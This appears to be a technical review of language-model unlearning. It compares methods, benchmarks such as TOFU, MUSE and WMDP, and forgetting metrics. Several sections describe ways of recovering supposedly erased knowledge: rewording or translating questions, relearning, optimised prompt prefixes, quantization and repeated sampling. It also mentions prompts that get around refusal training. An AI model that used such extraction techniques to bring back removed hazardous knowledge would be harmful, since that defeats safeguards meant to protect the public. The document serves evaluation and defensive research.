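# How Language Model Unlearning Methods Compare: Forgetting, Retained Ability and Robustness

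## What is compared: the task, the methods and the benchmarks

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge but keeps its other abilities. A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its knowledge is spread over billions of numerical weights, not stored in records that an operator could find and delete. Removing a document from the training data therefore does not change a model that has already trained on it.

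The first motive for unlearning was privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, point out that two people's requests may arrive a month apart, each with its own 30-day deadline, so a company may have to unlearn repeatedly. Copyright suits against OpenAI and GitHub raised the same problem for books and code. A more recent motive is safety. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, want to remove knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. Developers mostly guard against such uses by training models to refuse, but attackers keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. Those prompts would be of little use against a model that lacks the knowledge.

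The sure way to remove a document's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without it, which researchers call exact unlearning. For a large model, this takes far too much compute to do on request. Some schemes reduce the compute by splitting the training data into shards and retraining only the affected part, but Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, note that these are impractical once a developer has trained and deployed the model in the ordinary way. Approximate methods instead give the finished model a short extra round of training, which Lee and colleagues say takes negligible compute compared with retraining.

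That extra round usually uses two collections of text, a forget set whose content the model should lose and a retain set used to preserve its other knowledge. For data deletion, the goal is to match a retrained reference model, which is trained in the same way but without the forget set. That model may well guess the language a Chilean novelist writes in without having read about them, so perfect deletion does not mean zero correct answers.

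Selectivity is how well a method removes the target knowledge without harming other knowledge, especially closely related knowledge. Capability loss is the decline in a model's abilities outside the target.

### One objective with two goals

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a number called the loss. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the unlearning problem as a sum of two losses:

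$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ is the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as unlearning removes the target, the retain loss $\ell_r$ stays low if the model still performs well on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts.

Forgetting trades off against retention because both terms act on the same weights. At a minimum of the sum, the gradients cancel, $\nabla \ell_f = -\lambda \nabla \ell_r$, so any further small change of the weights that cuts the forget loss by $\varepsilon$ raises the retain loss by $\varepsilon/\lambda$. The exception is a point where both gradients are zero, which would require that the model can forget the target without disturbing anything in the retain set. A larger $\lambda$ moves the minimum toward better retention and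 weaker forgetting. The same $\lambda$ weights retention differently across methods because their forget losses have different scales.

Most runs stop after a fixed number of passes (epochs) through the forget set, well before the training objective reaches a minimum, so the number of epochs is another setting that affects the trade-off between forgetting and retained ability.

The two common forms of the retain loss are the ordinary training loss on retain examples and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities on those examples have drifted from the original model's. Papers sometimes use different forms under the same method name. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which presents a shared code library for unlearning experiments, reports that NPO had different formulations on two benchmarks. Readers should check the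 retain term before comparing NPO results from different tables.

Fan and colleagues sort twelve methods by whether the forget loss pushes the model's outputs away from the old answers, disturbs its internal representations, or trains it to refuse. In the formulas below, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the answer to forget, $p_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the current model gives that answer, and $p_0(y|x)$ is the probability under the original model, before unlearning. Many papers call the original model the "reference model", which is different from the retrained model. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the forget set unless marked otherwise.

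### Pushing outputs away

**Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training backwards. If $\ell(y|x)$ is the usual loss, the average of $-\log p$ over the answer's tokens, then

$$\ell_f = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(y|x)]$$

with no retain term at all. Each step makes the correct answer less likely. The logarithm has no floor, and the push does not weaken once the answer has become improbable, so training keeps tearing at weights that other text depends on. Lizzo and Heck describe the method as notoriously unstable at scale.

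**GradDiff**, short for gradient difference, adds the missing half:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\ell(y|x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\ell(y|x)]$$

Training raises the model's loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) weight the two terms equally and draw one random retain example for every forget example, which keeps the computation proportional to the size of the forget set. The forget term still has no lower bound, so it can outweigh the retain term in a long training run.

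**NPO**, negative preference optimization, puts in the floor. Its starting point is direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training on pairs of answers that makes the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less so, both relative to the original model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) drops the preferred answer and keeps the rejected one:

$$\ell_f = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}\right)\right]$$

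where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $r$ for the ratio $p_\theta/p_0$, this equals $\frac{2}{\beta}\mathbb{E}[\log(1+r^\beta)]$, the form that appears in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). It cannot fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound for the steadier training.

Differentiating the second form shows that NPO pushes each answer down as gradient ascent would, but multiplies the push by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor is 1 at the start, when $r=1$, and shrinks toward zero as the answer becomes less likely. The rate depends heavily on $\beta$. For an answer that has become a thousand times less likely, the factor is still about 0.67 at $\beta=0.1$, the value that Lee and colleagues use, but only 0.06 at $\beta=0.5$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor approaches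 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

**SimNPO** removes the original model from the formula and divides by the answer's length $|y|$:

$$\ell_f = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y|x) - \delta\right)\right]$$

Dorna and colleagues include the constant $\delta$, which Fan and colleagues leave out. In SimNPO, the factor that scales the push on each answer depends on how likely the answer still is per token, rather than on how far its probability has moved. NPO starts with the same factor for every answer, including those the model barely knew, whereas SimNPO pushes harder on answers the model knows well. With $\beta=4.5$ and $\delta=0$, SimNPO gives an answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.9 a factor of 0.77, and one at 0.3 a factor below 0.01.

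**UNDIAL** gives the model a fixed target to imitate. For each token of the forget answer, it takes the original model's raw scores (logits) over the vocabulary, subtracts $\beta$ from the score of the correct token, and trains the model to match the resulting probabilities:

$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}(z_0 - \beta \mathbf{1}_{y}) \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(z_\theta)\right)\right]$$

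Here $z_0$ and $z_\theta$ are the original and current scores, $\mathbf{1}_y$ picks out the correct token, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Subtracting $\beta$ from that token's score divides its odds by $e^\beta$. At $\beta=3$, a token with probability 0.9 drops to about 0.31, and the loss cannot fall further once the model gets there. Fan and colleagues do not classify UNDIAL, but it fits best here because it acts on output probabilities and teaches no replacement answer.

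### Disturbing representations

**RMU**, representation misdirection for unlearning, ignores the answers and works on activations, the vectors of numbers that a model's layers compute as it reads text. Writing $M_\theta(x)$ for the activations at one chosen layer and $M_0(x)$ for those of the original model, the two losses are

$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\|M_\theta(x) - c\,u\|_2^2, \qquad \ell_r = \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\|M_\theta(x) - M_0(x)\|_2^2$$

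where $u$ is a random vector, drawn once, and $c$ sets its size. On forget texts the layer's output moves toward noise, and the later layers have to work from that. On retain texts the output stays where it was. Dorna and colleagues update only the chosen layer and the two before it, so most of the model's weights never change.

Li and colleagues, who introduced RMU, also describe a version called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), which is why some early result tables use that label. CUT replaces RMU's random target with the original activations, shifted by the difference between the model's activations for "You are a novice at" a hazardous topic and for "You are an expert at" it.

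### Training refusals and other replacement answers

**IdkNLL** is plain further training on new labels. It pairs each forget question with one of 100 variants of "I do not know the answer", $y_{\mathrm{idk}}$, and minimizes

$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(y_{\mathrm{idk}}|x)]$$

next to the ordinary loss on the retain set. Nothing in this loss directly lowers the probability of the old answer, except that a refusal leaves less probability for everything else. Maini and colleagues call the method "preference optimization", which invites confusion, because its loss contains no preference pairs.

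**IdkDPO** does use pairs. The refusal is the preferred answer and the original answer is the rejected one:

$$\ell_f = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_{\mathrm{idk}}|x)}{p_0(y_{\mathrm{idk}}|x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}\right)\right]$$

The model now raises the refusal and suppresses the fact in the same step. (Dorna and colleagues print a minus sign before the first term as well. That would suppress the refusal too, and is evidently a misprint.)

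**AltPO** uses the same formula as IdkDPO but replaces the refusal with a false but plausible answer that the model itself generates, such as a different genre for the novelist. These answers compete with the old fact, and the model still answers in fluent sentences. Fan and colleagues do not place AltPO in a family.

**ELM** gets its replacement by prompting the original model. The name stands for "erasing language memory" in the paper that introduced the method and "erasing via language modeling" in Fan and colleagues' paper.

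This method gives the original model hazardous text after a prefix such as "As a novice in bioweapons". The forget loss trains the unlearned model to match the resulting predictions when given the same text without the prefix. Fan and colleagues classify this as a refusal method because the prefix steers the outputs toward something like a refusal.

The rest of the twelve methods modify existing ones. NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM change how NPO trains to make the knowledge harder to restore through later training. RMU+LAT and TAR do the same for RMU; RMU+LAT uses adversarial training on the activations, and TAR uses meta-learning. RR replaces RMU's squared distance with cosine similarity to the original activations, and IDK+AP adds a loss that preserves normal answers to retain questions.

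Inventors and judges overlap in this field. Fan and Liu, who co-wrote the twelve-method study, also co-wrote SimNPO, and Dorna and Mekala co-wrote AltPO.

### The benchmarks

| Benchmark | Forget set | Retain set | Fine-tunes the target in first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors (40, 200 or 400 question-answer pairs) | The other authors (3,960, 3,800 or 3,600 pairs) | Yes |
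| MUSE News | BBC articles, 0.8 million tokens | Other BBC articles, 1.6 million tokens | Yes |
| MUSE Books | The Harry Potter novels, 1.1 million tokens | Fan-wiki pages about them, 0.5 million tokens | Yes |
| WMDP | Biology papers and cybersecurity documents | Wikitext, a general Wikipedia corpus | No |

Nobody knows exactly what text a commercial model was trained on, or how often each passage appeared. TOFU avoids this problem by using 200 fictitious authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each one, based on attributes fixed in advance, such as birthplace, genre and the parents' jobs. In an early trial without fixed attributes, GPT-4 gave most authors birth years between 1970 and 1980 and often used "echoes" and "whispers" in book titles. These patterns might have let a model guess facts it was never trained on. The researchers then fine-tune a model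 by training it further on all 4,000 pairs, and apply unlearning methods to the result. Separate questions about real authors and world facts help measure how much unlearning harms the model's abilities on topics increasingly distant from what it is meant to forget.

MUSE uses real text at a larger scale. Lee and colleagues chose base models that had not seen it: Llama 2 7B came out before the BBC articles, which date from after August 2023, and the pretraining data of ICLM-7B did not include the Harry Potter books. They fine-tune each base model on the forget and retain sets together. GPT-4 wrote questions about the passages, so that a test can check for knowledge of the content as well as for word-for-word recall. (Elsewhere in the paper the Books forget set appears as 3.3 million tokens. That figure matches an enlarged News set built for tests of scale.)

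When a model first learns the target material through fine-tuning, producing the retrained reference model takes little compute, because researchers can fine-tune the same base model on the retain set alone without repeating any pretraining. Fan and colleagues object that the initial fine-tuning already damages general abilities, which makes it harder to measure how much damage unlearning does. This objection applies more to tests of general ability than to comparisons with the retrained model, which has undergone similar fine-tuning.

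WMDP omits this stage and uses models as their developers released them. Its main part is a test of 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, so that publishing the test would not spread the most dangerous knowledge itself. The unlearning method has to generalize from related documents, because it is never trained on the questions. These documents are papers from the PubMed database for biology and passages from the code-hosting site GitHub for cybersecurity. The Center for AI Safety's dataset page, *WMDP Benchmark*, lists about 24,500 entries in the biology forget corpus and 1,000 in the cybersecurity one. Li and colleagues did not apply unlearning to chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

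They also built retain sets from harmless biology and computing texts, but used Wikitext instead because training on text so close to the target tended to reteach it. Later work has kept that choice. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) pairs the WMDP corpora with Wikitext. The retain loss in these experiments therefore includes little that would specifically protect knowledge of ordinary virology or computer security. WMDP also doesn't supply a retrained reference model, since building one would mean finding all the relevant documents in the pretraining data and training again without them. The usual target is instead chance accuracy on the questions, which is 25%.

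## Choosing a measure of forgetting

Papers on unlearning score forgetting in a dozen or more ways. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), the lack of a common standard makes it hard to compare their results directly. This is partly because the scores are designed around different goals. Some improve as the model produces less of the forgotten answer, with zero as the best result. Others improve as the unlearned model gets closer to the retrained reference model. A method that over-forgets can therefore come first on one score and last on another.

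### Scores where lower is always better

One question in TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, is what genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The answer in the training data is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction."

**Answer probability** is how likely the model finds that exact sentence. With $x$ for the question and $y$ for the answer, Maini and colleagues compute

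$$p_\theta(y|x)^{1/|y|}$$

The exponent corrects for length, because the product of many token probabilities is tiny even when each one is high. If a four-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the product is 0.324 and the score is 0.324^(1/4), or about 0.75.

**ROUGE** looks at what the model actually writes. The usual version, ROUGE-L recall, finds the longest series of words that the reply $\hat y$ and the correct answer share in the same order, gaps allowed, and divides by the number of words in the correct answer:

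$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{length of longest shared series}(\hat y, y)}{\text{words in } y}$$

Suppose the model now writes the same sentence about Montenegro but ends it with "Romance". The answer is wrong, but the sentence scores 0.8 because eight of the ten words match. The reply "Montenegro is known for historical fiction" reveals the fact but scores only 0.3. ROUGE works better on MUSE, where the answers to questions are mostly a few key words. Lee and colleagues use it there for two measures, VerbMem and KnowMem. VerbMem gives the model the opening of a forget passage and compares its continuation with the real one. KnowMem compares the model's answers to questions about the passage with the correct answers.

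**Exact memorization** feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and counts how often its top guess for the next token is right:

$$\mathrm{EM} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k} \mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_v p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<k}) = y_k\}$$

Seventeen correct guesses on a 20-token answer give 0.85.

**Extraction strength** asks how much of the answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest without a mistake:

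$$\mathrm{ES} = 1 - \frac{1}{|y|}\min\{k : \text{the model continues } (x, y_{\le k}) \text{ with exactly } y_{>k}\}$$

If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to complete the rest correctly, its extraction strength is $1 - 5/20 = 0.75$. This can differ greatly from its exact memorization score. If the model's only wrong guess is the fifth token, exact memorization is 0.95 and extraction strength is 0.75. If the only wrong guess is the eighteenth token, exact memorization is still 0.95, but extraction strength drops to 0.10 because the tester has to supply 18 tokens before the model completes the rest correctly.

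**Multiple-choice accuracy** is the standard score on WMDP. As *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) defines it, the model's choice is the option it gives the highest probability:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{questions where the model's choice is correct}}{\text{all questions}}$$

On WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, a model that guesses at random will usually score within about 2.4 points of 25%, so methods that score 24% and 26% are tied. A model that scores far below 25% can probably still identify the right answers, since it avoids them consistently, so its lower score doesn't indicate better forgetting.

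The **entailment score** works for free-form answers. A separate model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, scores the reply 1 if the correct answer follows from it and 0 if not. It should give the "Romance" reply 0 and the "known for historical fiction" reply 1, whereas ROUGE ranks them the other way round. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports a real case of the same problem. The question was which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. Unlearning cut the answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.06 and its ROUGE-L score from 1.00 to 0.20, yet the reply still contained the correct answer, "English". Some researchers instead use a large language model as the judge, with a prompt that describes what counts as a leak, but both kinds of judge make mistakes that carry over into the score.

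### Scores where the retrained model is the target

Maini and colleagues' **truth ratio** compares wrong answers with the right one. They had GPT-4 paraphrase the correct answer, because a model trained on one exact wording may rate that wording unusually high, and write five false answers in the same style. With $\tilde y$ for the paraphrase and $\hat y$ for each false answer,

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat y} p_\theta(\hat y|x)^{1/|\hat y|}}{p_\theta(\tilde y|x)^{1/|\tilde y|}}$$

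If the false answers average 0.2 and the paraphrase scores 0.6, the ratio is 0.33. A higher ratio means that the model favours the truth less. Dorna and colleagues instead divide the right answer's probability by the sum of the right and wrong answers' probabilities, which gives 0.75 for the same numbers. In their version, a higher value means more knowledge. Readers therefore have to check whether a higher truth ratio in a given paper means more knowledge or less.

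Maini and colleagues then turn the ratio into a comparison with the retrained model, which they call **forget quality**. They compute the truth ratio of every forget question under both models, which gives two distributions. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds $D$, the largest gap between the two cumulative curves, and forget quality is the test's p-value. For two sets of $n$ questions each, their formula reduces to

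$$p = 2e^{-nD^2}$$

(capped at 1). A high p-value means that the test couldn't tell the models apart, which is weaker than showing that they are alike.

The p-value depends heavily on the number of questions. A gap of 0.15 gives $p \approx 0.81$ on TOFU's smallest forget set, which has 40 questions, and $p \approx 0.00025$ on the largest, which has 400. The same gap therefore looks like excellent forgetting on the smallest set and clear failure on the largest. At the common threshold of 0.05, a model passes with a gap of up to about 0.30 on 40 questions but only about 0.10 on 400.

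In Maini and colleagues' results, for example, a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on all the authors, before any unlearning, scored $5\times10^{-4}$ on the small set and $10^{-19}$ on the large one. These scores imply gaps ($D$) of roughly 0.45 and 0.33. The model was therefore closer to the retrained one on the large set, even though its score there was 15 orders of magnitude worse. Forget quality can rank methods on one forget set, but comparisons between sets need $D$.

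The test also detects differences unrelated to the forgotten facts. Llama 2 7B, as released, had never seen any of the authors, yet it scored only 0.003 on the 400 questions. Unlike the retrained model, it had not been fine-tuned on the other authors.

**Membership inference** takes the position of an outsider who tries to work out whether a text was in the training data. Models usually find text they trained on less surprising, so the attacker compares the model's surprise at forget passages with its surprise at similar passages it never saw. Lee and colleagues use Min-K% Prob, which looks only at each passage's least likely tokens. They summarize the attack as an AUC, here the chance that a random forget passage looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen one. For the retrained model this should be near 0.5. Their **PrivLeak** score is the relative difference from that model:

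$$\mathrm{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

The retrained model's AUC on MUSE News was 0.47, so an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.94 would have a PrivLeak of +100%. Negative values mean that the forget passages still look like text the model was trained on. Large positive values mean that they look even less like training text than passages the model has never seen, which also reveals that someone removed them. Lee and colleagues accept values between −5% and +5%.

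Their results on MUSE News contain both kinds of failure:

| Model | VerbMem | KnowMem | PrivLeak | Questions on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | +105.8% | 40.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | +5.2% | 0.0 |

NPO appears to do very well on VerbMem, scoring far below a model retrained without the articles, but it fails badly on PrivLeak. It also still answers many questions about the articles it can no longer recite. Gradient ascent gets perfect scores on VerbMem and question answering because it leaves the model unable to answer anything. It nearly passes PrivLeak too, presumably because a broken model assigns equally low probability to all text. Matching the retrained model on one statistic therefore doesn't show that a model still works,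 so each of these scores should be reported with a measure of retained utility.

GradDiff shows the same problem more clearly on TOFU. Dorna and colleagues give it 0.97 out of 1 for removing knowledge, compared with 0.31 for the retrained model. They give it 0.003 for resembling the retrained model under membership inference.

For a deletion request, the likeness scores fit the goal, and the other scores need to be reported alongside the retrained model's. For hazardous knowledge, there is usually no retrained model, and it is acceptable for a model to score lower on questions about pathogens than one never trained on the papers. The "lower is better" scores therefore make sense for hazardous knowledge, and the harm from over-forgetting should appear in the tests of what the model retains.

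### Testing the metrics themselves

A metric is only useful if it separates models that know something from models that don't. Dorna and colleagues tested whether 12 metrics do this, using Llama 3.2 1B and TOFU's 400-question forget set. They trained 30 models on data that included the forget facts, as the original questions, paraphrases or biographies. They trained another 30 without the correct facts, though some of these saw false answers to the same questions or biographies of celebrities. Within each group they varied the learning rate and stopped training after five or ten epochs. A metric's faithfulness is its AUC, the chance that it gives a random model with the knowledge a higher score than a random one without it.

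They also stress-tested the metrics in two ways, using models produced by eight unlearning methods. For each metric, they excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility or that the metric still judged to have the knowledge. The first test trained each model on the forget set for one more epoch and compared the rise in its score with the rise in the retrained model's. If the retrained model gains 0.2 and the unlearned one 0.4, the metric gets 0.5, because the larger gain suggests that the metric had missed knowledge that was still there. The second test quantized the models, storing their weights at lower precision (4 bits each). Quantization adds no information, so a metric loses points if a model's score rises afterwards.

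| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (four versions) | 0.81–0.93 | 0.48–0.61 | 0.40–0.59 | 0.61–0.71 |

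The overall score is a harmonic mean, which stays low if any part is low. Extraction strength scores highest, and Dorna and colleagues note that Qizhou Wang and colleagues also favoured it in an earlier comparison of four metrics. Its lead over the truth ratio comes entirely from the relearning test. Without that test the two would tie at 0.93, so there is no reason to prefer either for checking only whether a model currently has the facts.

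Membership inference is faithful because it separates the two groups of models well, but it is fragile because an unlearned model that passes may fail once someone compresses it. This is a problem for PrivLeak, which uses membership inference, because companies often compress models by quantizing them before release.

It is unclear how well this ranking generalizes, because it comes from one small model and one synthetic dataset, and each model had been trained on the facts at least five times. Extraction strength also requires a word-for-word answer, which suits TOFU but makes it a poor measure of knowledge that a model can express in many ways, such as how to culture a virus.

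### When the test changes the result

All these scores depend on how the tester asks the questions. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which rewording the questions raised unlearned models' scores tenfold. Translation can have a similar effect. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) used English text to remove information about TOFU authors from Llama 3. The model passed the forget-quality test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi written in its own script. They set the pass mark at 0.1, which is stricter than 0.05. They tested only their own unlearning method, so the size of the effect may differ for others.

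Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, go further and argue that some tests add knowledge to the model. When an unlearned model recovers after a little training on harmless data, researchers often conclude that it had the knowledge all along. To check this, Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in TOFU and trained Phi-1.5, which was released before the dataset, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy rose on the remaining questions, which they say were about other people. The model had never seen those facts, so it must have learned patterns in the invented authors or in the questions themselves. Researchers who run a relearning test on TOFU could mistake the same patterns for recovered memories.

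Prompts may also supply answers the model doesn't know. In one attack on WMDP, a computer search finds 100 tokens of odd-looking text that raise an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% when placed before every biology question. Feng and colleagues calculate that 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, and that encoding 55% of the answers would take about 1,430. To test whether prompts do this in practice, they trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the test until it had memorized the answers, then searched for a prefix that worked well on that copy. The same prefix raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. This suggests that the prefix supplied answers, but it may also have helped the model use knowledge it already had.

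The most practical finding concerns the answer format. There are two common ways to read a model's choice on a multiple-choice question. One shows it the four options and takes the most probable letter. The other takes the option $a$ whose full text is most probable per token:

$$\arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} p_\theta(\ell \mid \text{question and options}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \arg\max_{a}\; \frac{1}{|a|}\log p_\theta(a \mid \text{question})$$

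After relearning, unlearned models tended to regain their original accuracy when scored by answer letter, but not when scored by answer text. NPO models regained the least accuracy by text. The prefix attack scored 53.9% by letter and 26.3% when the model had to write the answer.

The answer format even changed how RMU and NPO compared. Feng and colleagues took the first 100 questions from each part of WMDP and searched for the shortest added text that would get the right answer from a model. Both methods made this slightly harder than with the original model when the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three, and much harder when it had to rank that letter above every other token in the vocabulary. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU still made it harder on biology and cybersecurity, while NPO tended to make it easier than before unlearning. Fan and colleagues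 likewise argue that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how much hazardous knowledge a method has removed.

Feng and colleagues recommend reporting leakage in several formats, along with how much information an attack could have supplied. They also recommend treating a successful extraction as strong evidence that the knowledge remains, and a failed one as inconclusive. Their experiments cover only two unlearning methods, so they show that these errors occur but not how often.

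### What a single answer hides

Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so gives the same reply every time. Deployed chatbots usually sample from the possible tokens instead. The temperature setting controls how evenly the choice spreads over those tokens, and the top-p setting cuts off the unlikely ones. If a model gives the first word of a forgotten answer a 5% chance, greedy decoding will never choose it, but sampling sometimes will, and the rest of the answer often follows with high probability.

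Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this by asking the same question $k$ times and keeping the worst reply:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

where $S_j$ is the score of reply $j$ on any of the measures above. In practice they draw 200 replies per question. With a yes-or-no score and $c$ leaks among $n$ replies, the estimate is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. If 10 of 200 replies leak, a single try reveals the fact 5% of the time and 16 tries reveal it 57% of the time.

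On TOFU they used the entailment score and left the sampling unrestricted, with temperature and top-p both at 1:

| Model | 1 reply | 16 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Retrained reference model | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| LoUK | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

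Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but the raw leak figures include correct guesses. The model in the second row never saw the authors and can only be guessing, yet it also "leaks" 62% of the answers in 128 tries. One of their MUSE questions asks for the new number of a Polish bus route that used to be 666. The retrained model also came up with the answer, 669, within 64 tries. Only the excess over the retrained model therefore counts as a leak. For NPO that excess is 0.04 with one reply and 0.12 with 128, so repeated sampling exposes knowledge that a single reply mostly hides, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

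RULE-GradDiff, the researchers' own method, adds the leaking replies to the forget set and trains on them again. It is nearly perfect by their measure, but it over-forgets by the deletion standard because it gives the right answer far less often than guessing would.

The number of tries can also change how methods rank. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that rankings stay the same in almost all their settings, with the exception of two recent methods, LoUK and BLUR-NPO. LoUK leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO with one try but slightly more with 128. Leakage also depends on the sampling settings, especially top-p. At a top-p of 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with more tries, even at a temperature of 1, so a developer who tests with those settings and deploys with looser ones will underestimate what users can extract from the model.

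## Measuring what unlearning costs the model

Most unlearning papers measure lost ability with one or two broad tests. The usual ones are MMLU, an exam of about 14,000 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, and Model Utility, the score that comes with TOFU. Both can detect when a model can no longer do anything, but they are much worse at detecting partial damage, such as the loss of one subject or poor answers to everyday requests.

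On narrower tests, nearly every method that removes much of the target knowledge also makes the model lose closely related knowledge and answer badly when a question mixes content to be forgotten with content to be retained. Damage to general writing and instruction following varies far more between methods, so comparing that damage is more useful for choosing a method.

### What the averages hide

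Maini and colleagues compute Model Utility from nine scores between 0 and 1. They take three measures (answer probability, ROUGE and a version of the truth ratio where higher is better) on three sets of questions (the retained authors, real authors and world facts). A harmonic mean combines the nine scores $s_i$:

$$\text{Model Utility} = \frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} 1/s_i}$$

With eight scores at 0.8 and one at 0.05, Model Utility is 0.30, while the ordinary average would be 0.72. But each score is an average over many questions. If a model completely forgets one in ten of the authors it should remember, its three scores on those authors fall from 0.80 to about 0.72, and Model Utility falls only from 0.80 to 0.77.

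MMLU has the same problem on a larger scale. These are Li and colleagues' results for RMU on the model Zephyr-7B, which Thaker, Hu and colleagues reprint in *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks:

| Part of MMLU | Questions | Before | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 166 | 52.4% | 25.9% |
| Computer security | 100 | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| College biology | 144 | 68.1% | 63.2% |
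| College computer science | 100 | 50.0% | 49.0% |
| All 57 subjects | 14,042 | 58.1% | 57.1% |

RMU lowered the model's virology score to chance level, but the overall score fell by only one percentage point. The model answered 44 fewer virology questions correctly, which is 0.3% of the exam. Across all four subjects it answered 72 fewer correctly, which accounts for half a percentage point.

### Knowledge close to the target

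The obvious remedy is to score the neighbouring subjects separately. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, do this for twelve methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The target is WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. The adjacent subjects are virology, college biology and computer security from MMLU, and the rest of MMLU stands for general knowledge. They report relative drops, so a fall from 60% to 45% accuracy counts as 25%:

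$$\text{drop} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

| Method | Drop on target | Drop on adjacent subjects | Perplexity on adjacent texts | Perplexity on Wikitext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48% | 28% | ×10² | ×1.0 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 54% | 49% | ×10⁵ | ×1.0 |
| NPO | 29% | 16% | ×10³⁰ | ×1.1 |
| SimNPO | 32% | 23% | ×10²⁹ | ×1.1 |
| DPO | 9% | 7% | ×10²⁸ | ×1.0 |
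| GradDiff | 55% | 59% | ×10⁷⁰ | ×10² |
| Gradient ascent | 55% | 57% | ×10⁷⁰ | ×10³ |

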